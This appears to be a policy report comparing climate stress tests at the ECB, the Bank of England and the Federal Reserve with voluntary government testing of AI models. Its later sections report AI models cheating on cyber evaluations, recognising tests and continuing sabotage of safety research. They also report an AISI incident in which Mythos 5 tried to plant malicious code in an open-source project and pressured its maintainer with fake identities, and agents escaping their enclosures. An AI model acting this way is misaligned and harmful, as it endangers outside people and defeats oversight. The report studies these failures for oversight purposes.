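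The ECB also published examples of good practice from the stress test and the thematic review, and updated both collections in May 2026. Elderson stresses that the examples are not legally binding and do not set expectations or standards. Other banks could therefore copy methods developed for the exercise, while the binding decisions dealt with more basic failings.

Binding rules on climate risk also came from elsewhere. A revised EU banking law requires banks to plan for the risks of moving to climate neutrality by 2050, and Elderson expected the ECB to assess these plans formally from 2027. In June 2025, Insurance Journal's *ECB Amends Bank Capital Reviews to Reflect Extreme Weather Risks* (2025) reported a change to the ECB's reviews of banks' capital. The ECB's rules for its own lending go further in quantifying the risk. From June 2026, they allow it to reduce the value it gives to certain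 assets that banks pledge as security, depending on how exposed the assets are to the transition. This adjustment is meant to protect the ECB as a lender and is separate from banking supervision.

### How a mild result weighed against a British capital rule

On the day the Bank of England published its results, Sam Woods, who ran the PRA, discussed what they meant for capital requirements in *Climate capital* (Woods, 2022). He agreed that capital should cover losses from climate change, as it does losses from any other risk. He opposed using capital requirements to encourage green lending, which he regarded as a decision for governments. He also doubted this would work, because an EU rule that reduced capital requirements for small-business loans had had little demonstrable effect.

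Woods said the existing rules might have gaps. For example, some capital calculations look only one year ahead, although climate risk builds up over decades. Woods also described gaps in the ability of firms and supervisors to measure that risk. The exercise was intended to help with measurement, so even perfect answers would not have settled how far ahead the capital rules should look.

Projected losses were equivalent to around 10-15% of annual profits, and Woods concluded from this that firms could absorb the cost of the transition without a worrying direct effect on their solvency. He said it was "not yet clear" that these costs required a fundamental change to capital requirements across the system. The response would have been quite different, he added, if the exercise had suggested a basic threat to firms' solvency.

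The argument rests on the difference between lower profits and lost capital. The bank with £100 billion of loans and £10 billion of capital might normally earn £1 billion a year. If climate change cost it £120 million a year, it would still earn £880 million and its capital would be untouched. Over 30 years, though, the total would be £3.6 billion. If half of that arrived in a single year, when a recession had already wiped out the bank's profit, its capital would fall to £8.2 billion. An average reduction in profits therefore shows that a bank can bear a steady cost, but is little guide to how it would cope with a sudden one.

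Woods warned readers to take any positive message "with a major pinch of salt", because the projections were very uncertain and lower profits would leave firms more vulnerable to other shocks. He called banks' trading losses the exercise's most notable exclusion, since a sudden transition might be most likely to show up there. He also left open whether capital was high enough to guard against unexpected shocks, whether it was in the right places, and whether firms needed stronger incentives to improve their methods.

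In Britain, a mild exploratory result counted against a binding rule. The Bank of England had promised not to set capital requirements from the exercise, but the head of its Prudential Regulation Authority then cited the projected losses, which left out banks' trading, as a reason to doubt that the system needed a fundamental change.

A severe result might not have led to a rule either. Banks could have replied, with some justice, that the models were too crude to justify a higher capital requirement. An exploratory exercise can therefore leave the existing rules in place whatever the result, because opponents of a new rule can cite low losses as evidence that it is unnecessary and high losses as evidence that the method is unreliable. Woods did not argue this way and said the results were not the last word, but capital requirements stay as they are until someone makes a convincing case for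 changing them.

Woods also promised further work on the question and a conference later that year. In March 2023, the Bank reported that it was uncertain whether firms held enough capital for future climate losses, because of gaps in the rules and in the firms' abilities. It did not propose a new requirement.

### Stronger British expectations

In December 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) replaced its 2019 expectations with *SS5/25* (2025), first published as SS4/25. *SS5/25* covers governance, risk management, scenario analysis, data and disclosure, with further sections for banks and insurers. In *PS25/25* (2025), the PRA explained that it made the change because firms had asked for more clarity, international standards had developed and progress since 2019 had been uneven.

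Several of the new expectations match weaknesses that firms had shown in the Bank of England's exercise. Firms had followed much the same plan in every scenario, and the PRA now wants them to show how the results of scenario analysis inform their business decisions. It also wants them to examine their data sources critically. Firms and supervisors had learned about these problems in other ways too, so the match does not prove that the exercise caused the change.

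The PRA softened some of its proposals after consulting firms. It had proposed that firms use conservative proxies where their data or models were inadequate, but the final version asks them only to choose appropriate proxies and understand the limitations. If a bank does not know whether a house on a flood plain has flood defences, a conservative proxy would assume that it has none, which would give the bank a reason to find out. An appropriate proxy might assume average defences, and the bank could then go years without checking. The PRA also dropped a proposal that firms quantify the uncertainty in their data, and now expects them to understand it.

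SS5/25 took effect immediately, and firms had six months to compare their practices with it and plan how to close any gaps. They did not have to close the gaps in that time, and supervisors at the PRA would not ask for evidence of the review until the six months were over. The PRA set no common date for firms to meet the expectations in full.

The PRA cannot fine a bank merely for departing from SS5/25, since a supervisory statement is not a rule. It can, however, use the statement to judge whether the bank complies with binding rules, such as those on risk management, and it can require the bank to hold a larger buffer if its risk management is weak. To fine the bank, the PRA has to show that a failing is serious enough to breach a more general rule. The ECB's case against ABANCA was much simpler, because the ECB had ordered the bank to do a particular piece of work by a particular date.

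Firms generally supported the new statement. None of the 59 responses to the PRA's proposals disputed the case for regulatory action. But several firms welcomed the approach because they preferred broad principles to detailed rules, and twelve responses raised concerns that parts of the draft could be read as prescriptive. Firms might have been less supportive of binding requirements.

### Guidance and withdrawal in the United States

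The three agencies that share most of the federal supervision of American banks began drafting guidance on climate risk before the Federal Reserve ran its pilot. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) proposed a set of principles in December 2021, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in April 2022 and the Federal Reserve in December 2022, according to *Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*, a Federal Reserve staff memo by Van Der Weide, Sahni and colleagues (2025).

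The agencies issued the final principles in October 2023. By then the six banks in the pilot had submitted their answers, but the Federal Reserve did not publish the results until May 2024. Its staff may have drawn on the submissions when they finished the principles, but the main ideas were already in the drafts. The pilot and the principles were therefore parallel projects, and the United States never turned the findings of an exercise into rules.

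The principles applied to institutions with more than $100 billion in assets. They were guidance with no specific penalties attached, and covered areas including governance, planning, data and scenario analysis. When the agencies announced them, Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell said that banks needed to understand and manage their material risks, including those from climate change.

The Federal Reserve began to withdraw from this work on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump became president again, when it announced that it had left the Network for Greening the Financial System (Federal Reserve, 2025), the international group whose scenarios the Bank of England had adapted. It had joined in December 2020, according to AFP's *US Fed withdraws from global climate change initiative* (2025). The Federal Reserve said that the network's work had expanded into matters outside the central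 bank's legal mandate. Its governors voted 5-0 to leave, with two abstaining, according to Yung's *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggested that the Federal Reserve had chosen to "read the room", and the FDIC left at about the same time.

The OCC withdrew from the principles in March 2025, and on 16 October the three agencies rescinded them. In the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management* (2025), the agencies argued that the principles were unnecessary because existing standards already required banks to manage all their material risks. The OCC's *Risk Management* (2025) added that the principles could distract banks from other risks.

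Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made the fullest case for withdrawal in *Statement on the Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management* (2025). She argued that the principles were vague about what data banks had to collect and would probably lead them to collect more and more. Banks' costs would then rise, she said, and they might stop serving some industries, which would have to pay more to borrow from other lenders. She also feared that regulators could use confidential supervision to make climate policy, which Congress had not asked them to do.

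Bowman's objection that is most relevant to exploratory exercises was that predictions beyond banks' usual planning period would be highly speculative and of little use for managing a bank. The principles suggested that banks might look at climate risks that far ahead. American banks plan two years ahead for the Federal Reserve's capital assessment, and the rules on how much ready cash they need cover 30 days or a year.

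This objection has some force against 30-year projections, which the ECB itself did not consider robust. It is weaker against the American pilot's hurricane scenarios, which covered a single year, though in the climate of 2050. Much of the data that banks lacked, such as whether a building had flood insurance, would also help them assess a storm next autumn.

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, voted against the withdrawal. In *Statement on the rescission of the principles for climate-related financial risk management*, Barr (2025) cited Hurricane Helene, the California wildfires and the floods in central Texas as evidence that the risks were growing. He objected that the rescission notice contained "literally no evidence" for dropping the principles after only two years. The full text of Waller's (2025) *Statement on Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk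 Management* was "Good riddance." Cook (2025) was more neutral in *Statement on the Recission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*, noting that banks benefit from stable supervisory expectations and that she expected large banks to keep monitoring weather risks anyway.

Critics outside the Federal Reserve called the decision political. In Green Central Banking's *US banking regulators withdraw climate risk principles* (2025), Jessye Waxman of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said the only relevant change since 2023 was the administration in power. Bloomberg Government's *Fed, FDIC Withdraw Climate-Related Financial Risk Standards* (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed pressure from Trump and Republican lawmakers.

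The agencies' arguments give this explanation some support. Bowman's statement largely repeats the objections she made in October 2023, when she voted against the principles and lost. The argument that existing standards were enough could also have been made then. By October 2025, five of the seven governors agreed to the withdrawal, but their published reasons contain little new evidence about climate risk or how the principles had worked. A regulator can still decide that an earlier decision was a mistake, and two years may be enough to learn that guidance costs more than it is worth, but in that case the agencies could have published the costs.

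The pilot, which had occupied six of the country's largest banks for half a year, hardly figured in the dispute. Neither the staff memo nor the statements by Barr, Bowman, Cook and Waller mention it. Apparently neither side found an argument in it that they wanted to use, although Barr could have pointed out that most of the banks lacked details of the buildings they lent against, and Bowman could have cited the banks' wide disagreements about the same borrowers as evidence that such estimates were speculative.

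### The bank test that had consequences from the start

The American bank test of 2009 had no exploratory stage. Supervisors examined how the largest banks would fare if the financial crisis worsened, and a handful of them had to raise capital as a result, according to congressional testimony in InsuranceNewsNet's *Stress Testing* (2024). The authorities published each bank's results. The total capital shortfall was $75 billion, according to an article by Informa Connect, an events company.

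Judge credits the $700 billion in public money that Congress had already given the Treasury for the test's rigour. Without such a fund, she explains, regulators hesitate to run any public exercise that might reveal bad news.

Suppose a supervisor announces that a bank is £1 billion short of capital. If investors refuse to provide the money, depositors may panic and withdraw theirs, and the announcement could bring down a bank that might otherwise have survived. A supervisor who foresees this has a reason to choose a milder scenario that the bank will pass. If the government has promised to supply the £1 billion, the supervisor can announce the shortfall more safely, and investors have more reason to believe good results too.

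A speech on the history of the test, reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet as *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), also attributes much of the test's success to government support. It adds that the FDIC had guaranteed banks' funding and the Federal Reserve had taken its own measures to support the economy. The public money also made rigour more important, since taxpayers would have paid for a mistake.

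The supervisors of 2009 had another advantage over those who ran the climate exercises. They were testing for a deep recession while one was under way, so they could base the scenario on hardships the economy was already suffering. They did not need an exploratory stage to find out whether anyone could measure the risk.

The climate exercises are consistent with Judge's argument, since none of the three authorities had a fund for banks that climate losses might weaken, and none ran a test that a bank could publicly fail. But the methods were immature, which was reason enough not to run such a test, and Judge's argument does not explain why the ECB later penalised banks publicly. A €187,650 penalty for late paperwork does not make depositors doubt a bank's survival, so the ECB could impose it without having rescue money ready.

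### Four conditions for binding follow-up

The three climate cases differ on four conditions that could plausibly affect whether an exploratory exercise leads to anything binding.

| Condition | Euro area | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written expectation before the exercise | Guide of 2020 | Expectations of 2019 | Drafts only |
| Legal power to enforce | Yes, used against individual banks | Yes, through more general rules | Yes, but the Federal Reserve ruled out supervisory consequences from the pilot |
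| Dated follow-up | Three deadlines in 2023-24, then new dates in binding decisions | Six-month review after December 2025, with no common date for full compliance | None tied to the pilot |
| Lasting political support | So far | So far | Lost by 2025 |
| Result | Binding decisions and two penalties | More detailed expectations | Guidance withdrawn |

The European and British supervisors had written expectations to measure banks against before they saw any results. In 2022 the ECB could tell a bank that it had fallen short of a guide published in 2020. To do the same, the Federal Reserve would have had to criticise banks for missing a standard that was still a draft when its pilot began.

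Deadlines seem to explain the difference better than legal power does, since all three authorities had considerable power over banks. The ECB's penalties grew by the day, so it had to set a deadline before it could impose them. Britain's PRA had real powers and had published written expectations, but six years after first setting them out it still described progress as uneven.

Political support is harder to judge because a supervisor can lose it quickly. The Bank of England's policy committees must take account of the government's economic policy, which includes the transition to net zero (Bank of England, in World Commerce Review's *The Road to Net Zero*, 2026). That gives them a reason to continue this work, but a different government could change the policy. The head of the ECB's Climate Change Centre told Insurance Journal that the bank considers climate risk relevant "regardless of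 any political wind". The ECB also has some protection from politics because no single national election can replace its leadership.

The ECB is not fully protected, however. In October 2025, Elderson (2025) acknowledged in *From charting the course to staying the course* that some might wonder whether debates about banks' competitiveness would weaken the ECB's commitment, but insisted that they would not. EU institutions were also discussing how many companies to exempt from sustainability reporting. Elderson warned that exempting too many would reduce the data available to banks, many of which already had to use proxies in the 2022 exercise. Lawmakers could therefore make the ECB's requirements harder to meet without changing its powers.

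Three cases cannot show which of these conditions is necessary. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and the climate exercises cover at most three. The conditions also affect one another, since a supervisor with secure political support can more easily set and enforce deadlines. Finally, anyone who lists conditions after seeing the results will tend to pick the ones that fit.

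The table leaves out some differences between the euro area and the other two jurisdictions, including the thematic review, which may have mattered more than the stress test. The history of a single case, ABANCA, is better evidence than the comparison. It began with an expectation, followed by a letter, a binding decision, a missed deadline and a penalty. Each step depended on the one before, and the scenario losses played no part in any of them.

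## What government tests of AI models have shown without penalties attached

The British and American governments already test advanced AI models without attaching penalties to the results, mainly through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither body can set a developer a deadline and penalise the company for missing it, as the ECB did with ABANCA. Developers mostly submit their models for testing voluntarily.

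### Who tests AI models, and on what terms

AISI is a research organisation within the British government. It began pre-release testing of models in the winter of 2023-24, according to its index of published work. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft that covers evaluating high-risk capabilities.

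These arrangements can give AISI much better access than an ordinary customer has. In November 2025, for example, it reported on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Advanced models also reason in writing before they answer, and customers usually see a summary at most. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers had the full reasoning of every model they examined. They also ran the models without the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. They knew less about how the developers had trained the models. When one model's conduct contradicted its own stated judgements, they suspected that its training was the cause but could not check without detailed information from the developer.

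CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to new models before and after release. By the end of that year, it and AISI had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, the two institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

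Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download and run them. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the most capable models are closed, and a government that wants to examine one before release, or without its filters, has to ask the developer for access.

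NIST has also run a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which tested applications built on AI models. It combined structured tests of the model, red-teaming, and field tests in which people used the application much as they normally would. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for risky ones. In one, a chatbot had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, which represented the general problem of keeping some information from users. Mistakes in such a test harm nobody, but an application that avoids spoilers may still be bad at protecting medical records.

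| | Basis | Access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary agreements; none needed for open-weight models | Varies; has included pre-release models, full reasoning and models without cyber filters | Can warn the developer and publish; cannot fine it or stop a release |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements; none needed for open-weight models | Models before and after release | Much the same |
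| International joint exercises | Cooperation between government institutes | Open and closed models, without naming them in the latest report | Lessons about method |
| ARIA pilot | Voluntary participation | Applications that teams submit | Research findings |

The European Commission, which takes part in the joint exercises, is in a different position because it also enforces the EU's AI law.

### How much a score depends on the tester

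AISI's work shows that elicitation can greatly change a test's result. Testers usually limit how much computing power an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) may use on each task. AISI found that raising this limit changed how capable the agents appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. AISI and the security company Irregular also found that testers need to give recent models a lot of computing power to see what they can do in cybersecurity.

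A simple case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

in ten attempts, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% in a hundred. One tester could report that the model usually fails and another that it nearly always succeeds, and both would be right about the same model.

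A low limit can also hide progress, because a newer model may make better use of extra time than an older one. Both might solve 20% of the tasks under a low limit, while under a high limit the newer one solves 60% and the older one 30%. A government that kept the low limit to compare results from year to year would conclude that nothing had changed. This is a reason to be careful about writing a testing budget into law, as it was with writing in the old statistical model behind the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test.

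Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, if an agent finds the answer in a file somebody left by mistake, an automatic scorer will credit it with a break-in it never carried out. To catch this, testers have to examine the record of the agent's actions, which may run to hundreds of steps.

Models can also recognise tests, and a model that does so may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one experiment, AISI placed an agent in a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. When AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, most continued a sabotage attempt in a small fraction of cases. AISI advised caution about these results because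 models increasingly recognise tests and its own tests covered few kinds of misconduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The Federal Reserve likewise left one bank out of its averages because its method was too different. The AI case is more worrying because the models that recognise tests best may well be the most capable ones.

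### What the joint exercises found about method

Government institutes from several countries cooperate in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have published three joint testing exercises, which are the closest thing to a common test that several authorities run.

The exercises began in November 2024 with a small trial on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. The trial's organisers reported that small differences in method could affect results. The next exercise tested how well models' safeguards worked in conversation in ten languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the findings. The third tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that its main aim was to learn how to test agents and that the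 scores were secondary.

Singapore led the part of the agent exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One task asked the agent to post some messages from a file, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave that message out or ask the user about it. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people from the institutes labelled the same records using a main sheet that did not show the models' verdicts.

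Testers increasingly rely on such judge models because people read slowly. But one judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15-36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23-41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In some tasks, an agent started to carry out a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as unsafe, but a judge model sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished.

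The error in a judge model's final score depends on the direction of its mistakes as well as their number. Suppose people find that an agent behaved safely in 46 of 100 tasks, and the judge model disagrees with them on 30 of the tasks. If it passes 25 tasks that people failed and fails 5 that they passed, its total is 66 safe results. If it makes 15 errors in each direction, its total is 46, the same as the people's, despite the 30 errors.

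People also sometimes disagreed with one another, for instance over whether a task was malicious. Seah and colleagues ask whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. One tester could call this a leak and another ordinary medical care. The institutes could settle the question by agreeing on a definition, but not by collecting more data. Similarly, a bank supervisor could tell banks how far to assume a company can raise its prices.

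The scores were rough. Each result came from a single run, and the margin of error for a model that passes about half of the 156 tasks is roughly eight percentage points either way. Small differences between languages therefore mean little. Translation errors sometimes broke the agents' software tools. Even in English, which needed no translation, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. Seah and colleagues warn that such failures make it hard to tell how safely agents will behave once they become more competent.

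South Korea's institute tested whether safety results varied with a setting that controls how random a model's output is. It did five runs at each of eleven values and found no significant difference. Larger models generally did better, but the larger version of one model did worse on fraud. The institute could not tell whether the worse result came from the model itself or from mistakes by the judge.

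None of this measures how much independent testers would disagree about the same model, because Singapore ran the main tests and sent the records to the other institutes to label, and France's variation used a different model. Each institute would have to test the same model separately, with its own instructions, tools and budget, to produce a figure comparable to the tenfold differences between British banks.

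Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, progressed from labelling results to writing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it had run a model. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise. The network is thus spreading some skills more widely than others. A government that can write good tasks but cannot run them would have trouble checking results sent by a developer.

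### What outsiders have learned about developers

The climate exercises revealed a lot about banks' data and skills. Government tests of AI have revealed much more about models than about the companies that make them. The participants in the agent exercise did not name the models. AISI has gone further in at least one area by testing the internal monitors that AI companies use on their own systems.

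The closest equivalent to the ECB's questionnaire is a pilot run in early 2026 by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR is not a government body and has no legal powers. It worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

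METR has also checked developers' own assessments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its model, but METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. It also cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The survey had much the same weakness as a bank's proxy data, because it relied on impressions instead of measurements.

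Anthropic published another risk report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An exploratory exercise should be able to produce findings like this, where two parties look at much the same evidence and disagree about whether a developer has reached its own threshold.

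The August review was part of a larger study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the process. Over eleven weeks, METR used the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

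Even with that access, the estimate depended heavily on method. METR's main calculation gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. A single evaluator therefore produced a wide range of estimates for one company, before anyone had compared several companies.

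METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe.

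The company made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, and bank supervisors also keep much of firms' data private, but they can act on what they have seen. METR can only publish, so when a company removes the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement. A government tester with no power over developers would be in a similar position.

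METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. So far there is little sign of that at Anthropic. In August, only three months after METR had found the company's February report inadequate, Anthropic gave METR much more access than an ordinary reviewer gets. But Anthropic could have refused, and METR would have had no way to compel it.

### When a test affects people outside it

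Unlike a bank's estimate of flood losses, an AI test can do real damage, because the tester runs the actual model and may connect it to the internet. In July 2026, during an AISI test, a model acted against people who had nothing to do with the test.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents had to solve a security challenge. AISI gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were common in such tests, because evaluators want to measure the most that a model can do. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test.

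| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed them until 28 July, when AISI's security team saw unusual data traffic and stopped the runs within about an hour.

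AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, it set up the task incorrectly, and the instructions wrongly implied that the agent could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system to monitor the test as it ran. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The faulty set-up was not the only cause, since agents also went beyond the scope of the test in some runs with correct instructions.

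Several AI companies had similar trouble in 2026. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their enclosure, earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by accident, and AISI had deliberately allowed access. In Martin's view, the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

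AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. During the incident, the model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore replayed the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly whether an attack would do harm.

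As the researchers added evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm.

In the climate exercises, a bank's answers to a questionnaire were a poor guide to whether its loss projections were honest. Similarly, a tester that relies on questions may get reassuring answers from an AI model that then acts differently. The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between what a model said and what it did in just three models.

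The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in any of the replays that Järviniemi and colleagues analysed. This may be a real improvement, but they think part of the explanation is that the model more often recognised that it might be in a test. No one can yet say how much of the change would last outside a test.

The incident mainly changed how AISI runs its own tests. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default, and has been introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. AISI (2026) argued in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI also informed the affected people, shared records with METR for an independent review and worked with both developers, though it could not order either company to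 change its model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside AISI's own analysis.

The test did what an exploratory exercise should do by exposing behaviour that AISI had not anticipated, but it also put strangers at risk without their knowledge. A fully simulated test would have been safer, but a model can more easily recognise an artificial setting as a test. Climate supervisors never had to choose between safety and realism in this way. The promise of no penalties that reassures a developer does not protect a volunteer whose software an agent attacks during the test.

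### Financial supervisors and AI

Financial supervisors are also preparing exercises on AI, although these concern banks and markets, not model developers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, to run AI-specific stress tests. QA Financial, a trade publication on software testing, reported the committee's finding that more than 75% of British financial firms were using AI, while neither authority ran an AI-specific test of cyber or market risk. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told the inquiry that such tests could be "extremely valuable".

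In its reply that spring, the Bank of England said it was running scenario analysis and simulations of how AI agents might behave in financial markets, QA Financial reported. It was particularly concerned about herding, in which many agents do the same thing at once. Suppose ten funds use trading agents built on the same model, and bad news leads all ten to sell the same bond. The price falls much further than if some funds had held or bought, and the fall may lead the agents to sell more. No fund can detect this danger by testing only its own agent, just as no bank in the climate exercise could see what would happen if every lender withdrew from the same customers.

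In the climate exercise, firms made the projections themselves. The Bank can learn about markets from a simulation it runs, but the simulation does not show whether a fund understands its own trading agent. The AI exercise that the Bank was reported in October to be considering, and the AI threats it plans to include in its 2027 resilience test, could reveal more about how well firms understand their own AI if firms have to produce the answers.

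The FCA's AI Live Testing comes closer to examining firms. Firms try out AI services in real-world conditions, with the regulator's support and oversight. Ed Towers, who leads the FCA's advanced analytics, said the aim was to get firms past endless trial projects. The FCA examines more than the model, including the setting in which a firm uses it, how staff supervise it, how the firm evaluates it and what controls it places on inputs and outputs. This is sensible because the same model can be safe in a tool that drafts letters and dangerous in one that moves customers' money. But firms with something to hide are unlikely to take part, because participation is voluntary.

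British financial authorities may also be able to reach AI developers directly through the Critical Third Parties regime. Once the Treasury has designated an outside company that provides critical services to finance, which can include AI and cloud companies, the authorities can investigate it and enforce requirements against it. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, complained after the Bank's reply that these powers were "sitting unused". Even if the Treasury used them, they would cover a developer because finance depended on it, and would not reach a model that was dangerous for other reasons.

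A capital requirement would not solve the problem for AI models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists in the Federal Reserve System, adapts the formula that banks use for expected losses. The adapted formula multiplies the chance that an agent takes a harmful action by the severity of the harm and by how far it spreads. If an agent acts harmfully in one task in 1,000, and each harmful action costs each of 20 customers $50,000, the expected harm is $1,000 per task.

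A bank can set money aside against a loss of that kind. But Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital, so their calculation produces a set of acceptable safeguards instead of an amount of money. They also prove that, where harm cannot be undone, detecting it does not make up for failing to prevent it. The proof makes the strong assumption that nobody can intercept the irreversible action in time, whereas the maintainer in the AISI incident did stop the malicious code. Their argument still matters for binding rules, because a developer that does badly in a test would have to restrict or delay the model instead of holding more funds.

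### Consent in place of a licence

The main difference between bank exercises and most AI testing is that a bank needs a licence and must provide the data its supervisor asks for. The Bank of England chose who took part in its climate exercise, what they had to submit and when, and it could follow up the next year. In AI testing outside the EU, the developer usually has a say in all of these decisions.

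A developer's willingness to take part depends on how it expects the test to turn out. Suppose it values the evaluator's expertise and the public goodwill at 10, and sees a 20% chance of a finding that would do it 30 units of harm. The expected harm is 6, so it agrees. If the evaluator then insists on publishing all of its evidence, and this raises the chance of a damaging finding to 40%, the expected harm is 12 and the developer declines. The evaluator must therefore choose between a weaker test and none, whereas a bank supervisor can tighten an exercise without losing any banks.

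Voluntary testing has worked better than this calculation might suggest. Developers have let AISI run their models without safety filters, have given METR their models' unedited reasoning, and have continued to cooperate after embarrassing results. But the developers that cooperate may be the more careful ones. If a careless developer stays out, the results will make the industry look safer than it is, and the authorities will learn little about the company that most needs examining. Banks could not refuse to take part in the climate exercises, so supervisors at least knew which ones had performed badly.

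## Whether AI testing is becoming a legal duty

Developers can still refuse a test by the British or American institutes, but the law increasingly requires them to examine their own models. The EU has gone furthest. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. California and New York have passed laws that mainly require developers to publish their safety procedures and follow them. Britain's government has been promising a law since 2024, but none has passed.

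### A duty to test and a duty to pass

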